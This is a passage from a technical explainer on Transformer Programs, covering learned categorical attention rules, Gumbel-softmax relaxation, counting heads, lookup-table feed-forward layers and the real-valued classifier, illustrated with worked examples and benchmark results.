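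On news articles, the program reached an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. Four coarse values per word evidently preserve enough information for this task, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of the embedding, because the rest of the architecture also differs.

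The choice of a word's values is also discrete, but Friedman and colleagues do not specify how they relax it. They say only that they initialize the embedding parameters with GloVe, a published set of word vectors with 300 numbers each, lower the temperature during training, and discretize the model at the end. The method they use for predicate rows could be applied here directly. Each word would have 32 scores for each of its four variables, or 1.28 million scores for the whole vocabulary, and Gumbel-softmax would turn each group of 32 into weights. Even the input blocks would then hold blends of values early in training, and the read gates would blend these again.

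### Ordinary transformers and Tracr

The stream of an ordinary transformer can also be broken down into variables, but there are many more of them and they overlap. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* proves that, under an assumption that simplifies layer normalization, the stream of a GPT-2-style transformer is a sum C₁v₁ + C₂v₂ + …, where each v is a variable and each C is a matrix of real numbers from the trained weights. An ordinary head passes on information from every variable in the stream, so every path through the network contributes its own variable. Without feed-forward layers, the stream starts with two variables, and each layer of H heads multiplies the number by H + 1. Three layers of eight heads give 2 × 9³ = 1,458 variables, compared with 26 in a Transformer Program of the same shape.

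*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes overlapping directions as a major obstacle to extracting symbolic programs. The paper's model also appends outputs and selects inputs with gates, but its variables are single numbers.

Tracr also keeps its variables in separate subspaces, but it starts from a finished program, so it has no gates to learn and can give each variable only the dimensions it needs. In the model that Lindner and colleagues compiled to compute the fraction of x's, the inputs take 12 of the 14 dimensions, and the two computed variables take one each. In a Transformer Program with learned gates, the gate adds categorical blocks together coordinate by coordinate during training, so all the blocks must have the same length, even if some variables use only a few of their k values.

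Separate blocks also make a variable easy to read. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains GPT-2 to carry out algorithms that Tracr has compiled. It recovers the variables from GPT-2's residual stream by applying a trained linear map into the compiled model's coordinates, then taking the largest coordinate in each variable's block. In a hard Transformer Program, taking the largest coordinate is enough to recover the exact value. But if a block in a soft model holds (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0), this gives index 1 and discards the rest, even if a later head was using it.

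## Categorical attention with a learned matching rule

The read gates select an attention head's query and key variables, and the predicate matrix determines which of their values match. A categorical head then copies its value variable from one matching position. In the soft model, the matching rule is a blend of several rules, and the head copies from a blend of several positions.

### From the rule to a choice of position

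The predicate matrix W_predicate has a row for each of the k query values and a column for each of the k key values. Each row contains a single 1. This constraint applies only to rows, so two query values can match the same key value, and some key values may match no query value, even though Friedman and colleagues call the mapping one-to-one.

To apply the rule to a sequence of N positions, the head calculates an N-by-N score matrix:

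S = xW_Q W_predicate (xW_K)ᵀ

Here x is the residual stream with one row per position, and W_Q and W_K are the projection matrices that the query and key gates define. In a hard model, every row of xW_Q and xW_K is one-hot. Multiplying a query row by the predicate matrix therefore selects one row of that matrix, and multiplying the result by a key selects one entry. The score Sᵢⱼ is the predicate's entry for the query value at position i and the key value at position j.

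Suppose a head matches a with c, b with a, c with a, and d with b, and both gates read the token variable. For the input "cab", the scores are:

| Query | Key c | Key a | Key b |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The head then applies hard attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score:

Aᵢ = One-hot(argmaxⱼ Sᵢⱼ)

In this example, every row of scores has exactly one 1, so it is clear which position to choose. The query c would match two positions in the input "caab" and none in "cbb". A head that copies a categorical value must still select exactly one position, so Friedman and colleagues adjust the scores.

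If nothing matches, the head attends to the first token of the sequence. The formula changes only the first column of the scores:

S̄ᵢ₁ = Sᵢ₁ + (1 − maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ)

If no position matches, the maximum is 0 and the formula gives the first position a score of 1. Otherwise, the maximum is 1 and the formula adds nothing. The first token in these tasks is always a special start symbol, so a head that reads tokens as its value copies the start symbol when it finds no match. Later modules can use that symbol as a sign that the search failed.

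If several positions match, the closest one wins. The head multiplies each score by a bias that depends on distance:

S̄ᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × bᵢ₋ⱼ

In most of the experiments, the bias falls from 1 at a distance of 1 to 1/N at a distance of N. A position's bias toward itself is also 1/N, so it attends to itself only if no other position matches. The bias depends only on distance, so matches one place to the left and one place to the right get equal scores. A model that attends in both directions needs a further convention to break the tie.

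The head has to apply the default before the distance bias. Suppose N is 8, the bias falls linearly, and the only match is six positions away. The bias reduces the match's score from 1 to 0.375. If the head applied the default afterwards, it would add 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 to the first position, which would then outscore the match. When the default is applied first, it adds nothing because the match still has a score of 1.

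### The two heads as code

In the letter-and-digit model, the first head copies the preceding token. Its query and key gates both read the position variable, and Friedman and colleagues print its matching rule as a Python function with a list of cases. The equivalent code below uses a dictionary and shorter names:

```python
match_1 = {0: 7, 1: 0, 2: 1, 3: 2, 4: 3,
           5: 4, 6: 5, 7: 6, 8: 7, 9: 0}

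def rule_1(query, key):
    return key == match_1[query]

pattern_1 = select_closest(positions, positions, rule_1)
previous_token = aggregate(pattern_1, tokens)
```

Each dictionary entry is one row of the predicate matrix. The original code uses `if` statements instead of a dictionary and groups query values that have the same match, such as positions 0 and 8, into one case. The library function `select_closest` takes the keys, the queries and the rule, in that order, and implements both the default and the preference for the closest match. `aggregate` then copies the token from the chosen position.

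The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. Each letter matches itself, and every other token matches the padding symbol, written here as PAD:

```python
def rule_2(query, key):
    wanted = query if query in "abcd" else PAD
    return key == wanted

pattern_2 = select_closest(previous_token, tokens, rule_2)
digit = aggregate(pattern_2, tokens)
```

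The input a1b2b2a1b includes every case that the two rules have to handle:

| Position | Token | First head's output | Second head attends to | Second head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 | start |
| 1 | a | start | 0 | start |
| 2 | 1 | a | 0 | start |
| 3 | b | 1 | 0 | start |
| 4 | 2 | b | 0 | start |
| 5 | b | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | 0 | start |
| 7 | a | 2 | 2 | 1 |
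| 8 | 1 | a | 0 | start |
| 9 | b | start | 6 | 2 |

The letter b first appears at position 3. None of the first head's outputs up to that point is a b, so the second head defaults to position 0 and copies the start symbol, which the classifier maps to "unknown". Digits also attend to position 0, because they match the padding symbol and this input contains no padding. The output for digits doesn't matter, since the task only requires predicting the digit that goes with each letter.

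The b at position 9 matches both position 4 and position 6. Position 6 is three steps away and position 4 is five, so with ten positions and a linear bias they score 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. The head therefore copies the 2 from position 6. Position 4 would have given the same answer, because each letter keeps its digit throughout a sequence. The tie rule determines which position the head reads here, but doesn't affect the program's accuracy.

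The first head also uses the default. Position 0 matches position 7, but this model can't attend to later positions, so the head falls back on position 0. Any other match in the row for position 0 would give the same result.

### Two relaxations at once

Training replaces two discrete choices in each categorical head with soft ones. The first is the choice of key value in each row of the predicate matrix. Each row has k learned scores, which Gumbel-softmax turns into weights that add up to 1. The second is the choice of which position to attend to, where Gumbel-softmax replaces the argmax.

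The choice of position has no learned scores of its own. It uses the scores in S, which come from the soft predicate and the soft gates. Suppose the gates have already hardened and the row for the query value b currently gives weights of 0.1 to a, 0.7 to b, 0.2 to c and 0 to d. If the keys in a four-token sequence are c, a, b and d, the scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. Without noise, the default or the distance bias, a softmax over positions gives:

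| Temperature | Key c | Key a | Key b | Key d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The predicate already puts 70% of its weight on b, but at a temperature of 3 the head takes only 29% of its output from the position holding b. The rest comes from positions the rule mostly excludes.

The gradient for a predicate score also has to pass through both softmaxes. With eight key values, each at a different position, even weights everywhere and a temperature of 3, a small increase in one predicate score raises the attention on the matching position by only about 0.0015 times the size of that increase. Adam compensates for small gradients, but not for the ambiguity over which of the two blends caused an error. This may be one reason attention proved harder to train than the feed-forward layers.

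The default also complicates training if its formula is applied to soft scores. When a row's eight weights are still equal, every position scores 0.125, and the default raises the first position's score to 0.125 + 0.875 = 1. The head is therefore biased toward the start symbol before it has learned any rule. If one match then gains weight and the start symbol has no weight in the row, the match overtakes the first position, ignoring distance, only when its score exceeds 0.5.

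### Attention scores that cannot grow

Learned gate scores have no upper limit, so training can widen the gap between two of them until one option is drawn nearly every time. Attention scores are limited because S contains only values between 0 and 1. Once the predicate row and the gates have fully settled, a match has a score of 1 before the distance bias, and further training can't raise it. Attention can then be sharpened only through the temperature or a constant that multiplies the scores.

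Without noise, lowering the temperature is enough. The next table gives the share of attention that goes to a single match among eight positions when all the other scores are 0. It assumes that the bias falls linearly and also applies during training:

| Temperature | Match at distance 1 | Match at distance 4 | Match at distance 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
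| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the start of training, even a perfect rule barely affects what the head copies, because the attention weights are close to the even split of 0.125 per position. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature by the same proportion at each step. On that schedule, an adjacent match gets half of the attention after about 31% of training. Attention to distant matches sharpens later because the bias lowers their scores.

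The choice between two matches sharpens last, because their scores differ by only 1/N if one is a single step farther away. With eight positions and a temperature of 0.1, the closer match gets 78% of the attention the two share. At the final temperature of 0.01, it gets practically all of it. With 32 positions, the maximum sentence length in the named entity task, the closer match gets 96% even at the final temperature, compared with 100% in the hard model.

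Gumbel noise changes these results considerably. By the Gumbel-max trick, which also motivates a model of self-attention in *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025), the probability that a position gets the largest weight is its softmax probability at temperature 1. If one match has a score of 1 and seven other positions have scores of 0, the match gets the largest weight with probability e/(e + 7), or 28%, whatever the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, the head would copy almost exactly one value, but in 72% of draws that value would come from the wrong position. With sixteen positions, the match would get the largest weight in only 15% of draws.

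Friedman and colleagues write the training attention as Aᵢ = Gumbel-softmax(Sᵢ), with no scale factor. Taken literally, with standard noise, this formula has the problem just described. An implementation could avoid the problem by leaving out the noise for this choice, which gives the weights in the table above, or by multiplying the scores by a constant before adding the noise. With a constant of 5, an adjacent match wins 95% of draws, and with 10 it wins 99.97%. The formula alone doesn't determine which of these an implementation does.

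The accuracy of the extracted programs doesn't show which reading is correct either. The hard model drops the noise and picks the highest score every time, so it would attend correctly even if the soft model usually picked the wrong position. Training might still find a good rule under the literal reading, since the match would win 2.7 times as often as any other single position. But the layers above would learn from mostly wrong inputs, and the soft model could end up less accurate than the hard one. Anyone comparing the two models therefore needs to know how the implementation handles noise and scaling.

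### What a single match per row can express

A row with a single 1 can express more than "match the same letter" or "match the preceding position". For example, in a program for Dyck-2, one second-layer head uses the position as its query and the output of a feed-forward layer as its key. That layer outputs 13 when an opening bracket is immediately followed by a closing bracket of the wrong type. In the head's predicate matrix, fifteen of the sixteen positions match the value 13, so the rule hardly depends on the query, and the head copies the nearest sign of an error to other positions in the string. The extracted code needs only two cases because fifteen rows are identical.

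The rule "attend to all smaller values" is much harder to express. Several RASP solutions by Weiss and colleagues use it for sorting, because the number of smaller tokens gives a token's place in the sorted output. In "dbca", three letters are smaller than d, one is smaller than b, two are smaller than c and none is smaller than a, which gives the order "abcd". With four letters, the rule corresponds to this matrix:

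| Query | Key a | Key b | Key c | Key d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the row for b has a single 1. With eight values, the full rule has 28 matches, and a Transformer Program's predicate matrix can include at most seven of them, one for each value except the smallest. Counting smaller tokens would take seven counting heads instead of one, each covering a different part of the table, and later parts of the network would have to add up the seven counts.

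Categorical heads have a similar problem. To copy the nearest letter smaller than c, a head would have to match both a and b. Two heads could separately fetch the nearest a and the nearest b, but the program would need more heads and a comparison to find which is closer.

The trained programs sort short inputs well without this rule. The best one has three layers with eight heads each and reaches a token accuracy of 99.83% on sequences of up to eight tokens, while the RASP solution needs two layers with one head each. Friedman and colleagues also examined a smaller sorting program with two layers and four heads per layer, which is more than 99% accurate and about 300 lines long without the classifier's weights. One of its first-layer heads matches positions 1 and 2 with the digit 1, and positions 3 to 6 with the digit 4. If the input contains a 1, the classifier becomes more likely to output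 1 at the early positions, and likewise for 4 at the later ones.

This head uses the fact that small digits usually end up near the front of a sorted sequence, without comparing any two tokens. The program combines many such clues, and Friedman and colleagues describe some of the learned solutions as brittle heuristics. High accuracy on short inputs is therefore weak evidence that a program implements a general sorting method.

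### Several matches per row

The predicate matrix could allow any number of 1s in a row. Friedman and colleagues suggest learning such a matrix with a Gumbel-sigmoid, which treats each entry as a separate yes-or-no choice. An entry with a learned score s gets the value

1 / (1 + exp(−(s + g − g′)/τ))

where g and g′ are independent draws of Gumbel noise. This is Gumbel-softmax with two options, "match" and "no match". The value approaches 0 or 1 as the temperature falls, and it ends up above one half with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The entries in a row no longer compete for a total weight of 1, so the row for d can match a, b and c at the same time.

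Without the requirement that each row have exactly one match, the number of learned scores would stay at k², but the number of possible rules would grow. With eight values, it would rise from 8⁸, or about 17 million, to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A categorical head would still copy from only one position, but the tie rule would matter more often because more positions would match.

In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues found that models with these matrices performed about as well as the originals but were harder to understand. A person can summarize the "smaller than" table as "key < query", but a learned matrix may have an arbitrary set of matches in each row, all of which a reader has to go through. The similar performance suggests that the restriction to a single match didn't limit accuracy on those tasks, although a preliminary result without reported accuracies can't rule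 out a benefit from learned matrices on particular tasks such as sorting.

### Ranking the matches

Another extension uses a scoring function to choose between several matches, instead of always taking the closest one. Weiss and colleagues describe such an operation in RASP, called `select_best`. It takes a yes-or-no predicate and a function that assigns a real number to each query-key pair, and it attends to the match with the highest number.

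Friedman and colleagues give the example of a transformer that processes nested brackets. It attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current nesting depth, using each position's index as its score. If the model can attend only to earlier positions, the closest match is already the most recent one, so the existing tie rule would be enough. The score would make a difference in a model that attends in both directions, because the closest match may come later in the string.

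Friedman and colleagues consider this extension relatively straightforward to add, but it would make programs longer. Each query value currently needs only one key value, but with scores it would need a ranking of all k key values. With eight key values, each query value would have 40,320 possible rankings instead of eight options.

Scores would also make individual examples harder to follow. With the current rule, if position 9 attends to position 6, a reader knows that position 6 holds the closest match. With scores, the link also implies that no other position had a higher-scoring key, so the reader has to consider the rest of the sequence to explain it. A later proposal, uncertainty-aware attention, combines score-based and categorical attention to try to improve training.

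## Counting heads, lookup tables and the real-valued classifier

A copying head can fetch the nearest b in a string, but it can't count the b's or check whether a closing bracket fits the bracket before it. Friedman and colleagues therefore add heads that count matches and feed-forward layers that work as lookup tables. A linear classifier, the only part that keeps real-valued weights, then turns all the variables in the stream into an answer.

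### Heads that add up their matches

Counting heads use numerical attention. They match queries with keys in the same way as copying heads, but the value gate selects a numerical variable, which holds a whole number and fills one coordinate of the stream instead of k. The output at position i is

Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ × value(j)

The score Sᵢⱼ is again 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The head adds up the values at all matching positions, so it needs no argmax or tie-breaking rule. If nothing matches, the output is 0.

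At the input, the stream holds one numerical variable, `ones`, which equals 1 at every position and stays fixed during training. A head that reads `ones` counts its matches, and a head in a later layer can add up those counts:

```python
def same_token(query, key):
    return key == query

pattern = select(tokens, tokens, same_token)
count = aggregate_sum(pattern, ones)
sum_of_counts = aggregate_sum(pattern, count)
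```

For the string "abbc", this gives:

| Token | a | b | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `sum_of_counts` | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A head's outputs are always whole numbers, because it only multiplies whole numbers by 0 or 1 and adds them. With N positions, a first-layer count is at most N. A second-layer head adds at most N such counts, so its output is at most N², and the limit in the third layer is likewise N³. With eight positions, the limits are 8, 64 and 512.

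A sum of counts is often harder to describe in words than a single count. In the example, the sum is the square of the count, because each of the two b's contributes a 2. Friedman and colleagues report that in trained programs with four counting heads per layer, 83% of the second-layer counting heads and 79% of the third-layer ones read an earlier count instead of `ones`. A gate that chose at random would pick an earlier count 80% of the time in the second layer, where the options are `ones` and four earlier counts, and 89% of the time in the third, where they are `ones` and eight earlier counts. The reported shares are therefore weak evidence that sums of counts help with these tasks.

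Ordinary attention can't count in this way because it averages. The average of `ones` over the matching positions is 1 whether there are two matches or seven. Tracr works around this with an attention head and a feed-forward layer. The head attends to the start symbol as well as the matches, and averages a variable that is 1 at the start symbol and 0 elsewhere. With three matches the average is 1/4, which the feed-forward layer converts to 3. Friedman and colleagues build the sum into the head, so the model doesn't have to learn this workaround.

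Zhang and colleagues use "numerical attention" differently, for heads that copy a number from a single position. In their model, a feed-forward network does all the arithmetic, and the researchers later turn this network into formulas by symbolic regression.

### Soft counts during training

A counting head has one relaxation fewer than a copying head because it does not choose a position. Training still softens its gates and predicate rows. Suppose the gates have hardened and the predicate row for b gives weights of 0.1 to a, 0.7 to b and 0.2 to c. In "abbc", the soft count at each b is 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.7, compared with 2 in the hard model.

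The effect of the score for b in this row on the soft count is

y × (n − m)/τ

where y is the current weight of b, n is the number of b's, m is the soft count and τ is the temperature. With eight possible values, equal weights, a temperature of 3 and three b's among eight tokens, this comes to 0.125 × (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.083. If all eight values occur equally often, it is zero, because shifting weight from one value to another leaves the total unchanged. The head learns its matching rule only from inputs in which some values are more common than others.

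Errors in soft counts multiply from layer to layer. In a string of seven identical tokens, a head that gives each correct match a weight of 0.9 counts 6.3 instead of 7. If a second head with the same weight adds up these counts, it gets 39.7 instead of 49. Later layers therefore train on numbers that can be far from those they will receive in the extracted program.

### Programs without numerical variables

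To test how much the numerical parts contribute, Friedman and colleagues repeated the benchmark with categorical variables only. All heads were copying heads, and all lookup tables read categorical variables. These are the token accuracies:

| Task | With numerical variables | Categorical only |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.75% |
| Histogram | 100% | 83.20% |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 55.89% |
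| Sort | 99.83% | 99.99% |
| Most-frequent | 75.69% | 64.13% |
| Dyck-1 | 99.30% | 99.43% |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09% | 99.17% |

Accuracy fell on the three tasks that depend on counting and stayed about the same on the other four. A larger model didn't make up for the loss. The best categorical program for histogram had three layers with eight heads each, while the best program with counting heads had one layer with four. In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues ran their own search over model sizes and got perfect test accuracy on histogram with one layer, two heads and two feed-forward layers. Half the heads in such a model are counting heads, so one counting head was enough.

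The categorical model could have solved histogram, however. Eight first-layer heads can each copy the token at one fixed position to every other position. Eight lookup tables, four in the first layer and four in the second, can then compare these copies with the current token, and the classifier can add up the results. This program fits within the size that Friedman and colleagues used, so the model scored 83.20% because training failed to find it. Numerical attention makes the counting solution much easier to find, because it needs only one head with a simple matching rule instead of sixteen modules that have to work together. Standard transformers generally outperformed Transformer Programs except on the two histogram tasks, and Friedman and colleagues suggest a similar reason for this exception.

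The Dyck results are more surprising, since the natural way to check brackets is to count the open ones. The test strings may partly explain them. Friedman and colleagues generated about half of the test strings by choosing every bracket at random. In Dyck-1, half of these random strings start with a closing bracket, so the correct answer is F at every position. A program can get these right by detecting the first error and copying it forward, without counting.

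The size of the gap on double histogram is also uncertain. In *Reproduction Blog*, a group of students (Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues) reran five of the tasks with the published model sizes, including the numerical parts. They got 99.95% on histogram and 82.07% on most-frequent, but only 64.11% on double histogram, which is much closer to the categorical-only score than to the published 98.40%. Runs with 5,000 to 100,000 examples gave 63% to 68%. The published figures come from the best of several runs, and accuracy on this task varies widely with the seed, so the 42.5-point drop may exaggerate what numerical variables add in a typical run.

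A count also doesn't record where the matches were, which is a problem in the most-frequent task because the order of first appearance decides ties. A later extension, position-aware numerical attention, is meant to include these positions.

### Feed-forward layers as lookup tables

Each feed-forward layer in the benchmark models reads two variables, either both categorical or both numerical, and writes one categorical variable. For categorical inputs, Friedman and colleagues define the output as

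z = One-hot(argmax f(xW))

The matrix W represents the two read gates and extracts two blocks of k coordinates from the stream x. The function f, an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, maps these 2k numbers to k scores. The layer outputs the option with the highest score.

The weights inside f can take any values, and nobody has to interpret them. Once the gates have hardened, each input is a pair of values, and with cardinality k there are only k² pairs. The extraction procedure runs the network on every pair and records the results in a table, which takes 64 runs for cardinality 8 and 256 for cardinality 16. The table reproduces the layer exactly, however complicated f is.

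During training, Gumbel-softmax replaces the argmax, as it does in categorical attention. But here the scores have no upper limit, so the layer can make one option win nearly every draw even at a fixed temperature.

This arrangement also avoids a direct search through tables. With cardinality 8, there are 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible tables. Gradient descent instead adjusts the real-valued weights of f, and each adjustment can change many table entries at once. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention heads of a reverse program by hand and trained the feed-forward layer, the layer learned to subtract one variable from the other.

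The table covers only pairs of definite values, so it does not record how f learned to respond to the blends of values it receives during training.

### A bracket table from Dyck-2

One first-layer table in a Dyck-2 program shows how such a layer works together with attention. A copying head first fetches the preceding token. The table then reads the current token and this copy, and it returns one of four values:

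| Preceding token | Current ( | Current ) | Current { | Current } |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 7 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| ) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| { | 7 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| } | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The numbers are arbitrary names for categories. The value 13 marks a mismatched pair, and 7 marks two opening brackets in a row. The other two categories are less clear-cut. Most cases where an opening bracket follows a closing one have the value 0, but "{" after ")" has the value 4.

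In the string "({})(}", the table gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | { | } | ) | ( | } |
| Preceding token | start | ( | { | } | ) | ( |
| Table output | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Correct answer | P | P | P | T | P | F |

The 13 appears where the string becomes invalid. If more brackets followed, the second-layer head described earlier would copy the 13 to their positions.

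This circuit catches only errors between neighbouring brackets. In "(()}", the last bracket is the wrong type to close the first, but its neighbour is ")", so the table returns 4. It also returns 4 at the end of "{()}", which is balanced. The program needs other heads and tables to tell the two strings apart.

The full table has 256 entries because the cardinality is 16, but Dyck-2 has only four brackets and a few special symbols. The extraction procedure removes branches that no input can reach and makes the most common output (7 in this table) the default, so the code lists only the exceptions. These steps, along with similar ones for attention, shorten the best histogram program from 324 lines to 160, the best Dyck-2 program from 5,406 to 733, and the best Dyck-1 program from 9,975 to 892.

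### Tables that read counts

Numerical inputs can make tables much larger. A first-layer count has N + 1 possible values, from 0 to N, and a sum of such counts can have up to N² + 1. The limits for a table with two inputs of the same kind are:

| Inputs | Entries at N = 8 | Entries at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two categorical variables (k = N) | 64 | 256 |
| Two first-layer counts | 81 | 289 |
| Two second-layer sums | 4,225 | 66,049 |
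| Two third-layer sums | 263,169 | 16,785,409 |

Many of these entries can never occur. The sum of counts in the "abbc" example is always a square, so with eight positions it takes at most nine of its 65 possible values. But a general limit can't account for this, because it doesn't depend on the matching rule a head has learned.

Enumeration works only because every number in the program starts from the constant 1. Friedman and colleagues considered letting the model learn its own numerical inputs, as RASP allows. Such inputs could take any real value, so it might no longer be possible to list every case a table has to cover.

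In practice, a table over counts can be very short. In a program for double histogram, a counting head finds how often the current token occurs. A table reads this count with both of its gates and returns 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 if it is higher:

```python
def table(count):
    if count in {0, 1}:
        return 4
    return 0
```

For "abbc", the outputs are 4, 0, 0, 4, and the correct answers are 2, 1, 1, 2. The classifier treats an output of 0 as evidence for an answer of 1 or 2, and an output of 4 as evidence for an answer above 1. This makes sense for short inputs, where if one token occurs several times, another is unlikely to occur equally often. But in "aabbcc" every token occurs twice, so the table returns 0 everywhere while the correct answer is 3. The rule is statistical, and the program depends on other evidence to outweigh it in such cases.

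### The classifier that stays continuous

The classifier reads the final stream at each position and calculates a score for every possible answer. A categorical variable has a separate weight for each combination of value and answer. A numerical variable has one weight per answer, which the classifier multiplies by the variable's value:

score(answer) = Σ weight(variable, value, answer) + Σ weight(variable, answer) × value

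The first sum runs over the categorical variables and the second over the numerical ones. The program returns the answer with the highest total. In a talk about their paper, Friedman and colleagues describe the two stages as a "discrete feature extractor" and a "continuous feature classifier".

Keeping the weights continuous simplifies training, because gradient descent can adjust them without a relaxation. Such weights can also turn a count into an answer. Suppose each possible answer v gets 2v points per match, minus a fixed penalty of v². For a count of 3, the answers 2, 3 and 4 then have scores of 8, 9 and 8, so the correct answer ranks highest.

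A linear classifier can also do useful work by itself, as the text classification results of Friedman and colleagues show. Their program averages the final stream over all the words in a sentence and applies the classifier to the average. The baseline is naive Bayes, which also adds up a weight for each word but ignores word order:

| Task | Word-count baseline | Transformer Program | Standard transformer |
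|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a question | 74.8% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.9% | 77.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| Topic of a news article | 89.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% |

The program is clearly better than the baseline only on questions. On the other three tasks, adding up evidence from single words gets within about a point of the program's accuracy, so we can't tell much from these scores about whether the heads have learned anything useful.

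Because the scores are added together, it is also easy to see how much each one contributes. In a question that starts with "how many people", those three words have the highest scores for the category of questions that ask for a number. The same procedure works for any variable in any program, and Lee and colleagues used it to trace wrong answers to their causes.

### A count with no matching label

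One of the histogram programs that Lee and colleagues trained answered every example in its test set correctly. A formal verifier, a tool that searches for inputs with wrong answers, then found that the program failed on an input of seven 4s. The correct answer is 7 at every position, but the program returned 6.

The head correctly matched each 4 with all the 4s in the input and counted seven. But the program takes its possible answers from the column headings of the file that stores the classifier's weights. Those headings come from the answers in the training data, which didn't include a 7, so they ran only from 1 to 6. An answer of 7 requires a string of seven identical tokens. Only 6 of the 335,922 possible inputs are like this, so random sampling can easily miss all of them.

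This error would be hard to find by reading only the Python code, because the missing label is in a separate file. But once the verifier supplied the input, the cause was easy to identify, and the training data clearly needed larger counts.

The missing label explains only some of the failures. Lee and colleagues ran another histogram model of the same size, trained with a different seed, on all 335,922 inputs. It was wrong on 42, including all 6 inputs that require a 7. It also failed on 36 inputs in which a token occurred six times, even though the label 6 was available. Retraining on larger counts removed all these failures.

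One of the retrained programs reaches the answer 7 by an odd route. For seven copies of 4, the two highest-scoring answers at the first position get these contributions:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count (7) | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts (49) | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count is evidence against the right answer, but the sum of counts outweighs it because 49 multiplies the difference between two fairly small weights. The program is correct on every input in the domain, but someone who saw a count of 7 and an answer of 7 would probably assume a much more direct connection.

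### A correct count that leads to a wrong answer

The most-frequent task, which Lee and colleagues call frequency ranking, is harder for the classifier because no single count determines the answer. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct output is 4, 3, 1, but one of their programs returned 4, 4, 1.

At the first two output positions, one head counts how many 4s the input contains. It correctly finds four. At the second position, this count changes the scores as follows:

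| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without this contribution, the right answer would be ahead by about 0.1. Each counted occurrence lowers the score of answer 3 by 2.146 points but that of answer 4 by only 0.361, which reverses their order. Lee and colleagues caution that the count may also influence the answer through later modules, so leaving out this row doesn't show what the program would do without the head.

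The weights are partly sensible, since an input with many 4s is more likely to have 4 near the start of the ranking. But the head produces the same count at the first two positions, and the classifier multiplies it by the same weights at both. The extra support for 4 helps at the first position, but at the second a high count should lower the score for 4, which has already taken first place. A linear classifier can't weight a count differently depending on the position. Another module would have to combine the count and the position into a new variable, and the rest of this program didn't do enough to correct the score.

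Lee and colleagues also examined a program they had trained on more data with more ties. On the same input, it returned 4, 1, 1. At the second position, a head correctly counted two 3s, but this count lowered the score for answer 3 by 8.129 points and raised the score for answer 1 by 2.142. Answer 1 beat the runner-up, answer 4, by about 0.005 points. The discrete part of the program has no such narrow margins, because a rule there either matches or doesn't.

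### How readable the result is

The counting heads are a reasonable concession because they add one simple operation to the language, their outputs are exact, and one line of code can replace a large group of copying heads. First-layer counts are easier to understand than the equivalent categorical program. Sums of counts are less clear, and lookup tables that take them as input can become too large to print, but both are still ordinary discrete code.

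The classifier is harder to defend as readable. The first ranking program has 96 heads and feed-forward layers and 2,145 lines of Python, excluding the classifier. With 66 categorical variables of cardinality 8, 33 numerical variables and seven possible answers, the classifier has about 3,900 weights. The score tables show that a reader can trace a single answer through these weights, but Lee and colleagues could explain only particular errors this way and did not recover the ranking method as a whole.

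Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest understanding a program for a complex task as a collection of feature functions that a person can interpret individually, rather than as a single algorithm. Even that may be difficult. Oosterlaar and colleagues tried to analyse their extracted programs and found the flow of information too hard to follow on a large scale, though they said their inexperience with RASP may have contributed.

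The continuous weights also affect what the model learns. A head that supplies a weak statistical clue can lower the loss immediately, because the classifier can give it a small weight, while a head that carries out one step of a correct algorithm may be useless until the other steps are in place. Gradient descent is therefore less likely to find the algorithm when the classifier can combine dozens of clues. This is consistent with the heuristics in the sorting and double histogram programs.

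Replacing the classifier with discrete code would not always help. It would be easy for the histogram task, for which Lee and colleagues hand-wrote a one-layer program that counts matching tokens and looks up the label for each count. Their hand-written ranking program also makes its final decision with a lookup table, but that table grows so quickly with vocabulary size that it is practical only for very small inputs. The table's logic would be exact, but a reader would still have to make sense of thousands of entries.

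## Annealing and the accuracy lost when choices become discrete

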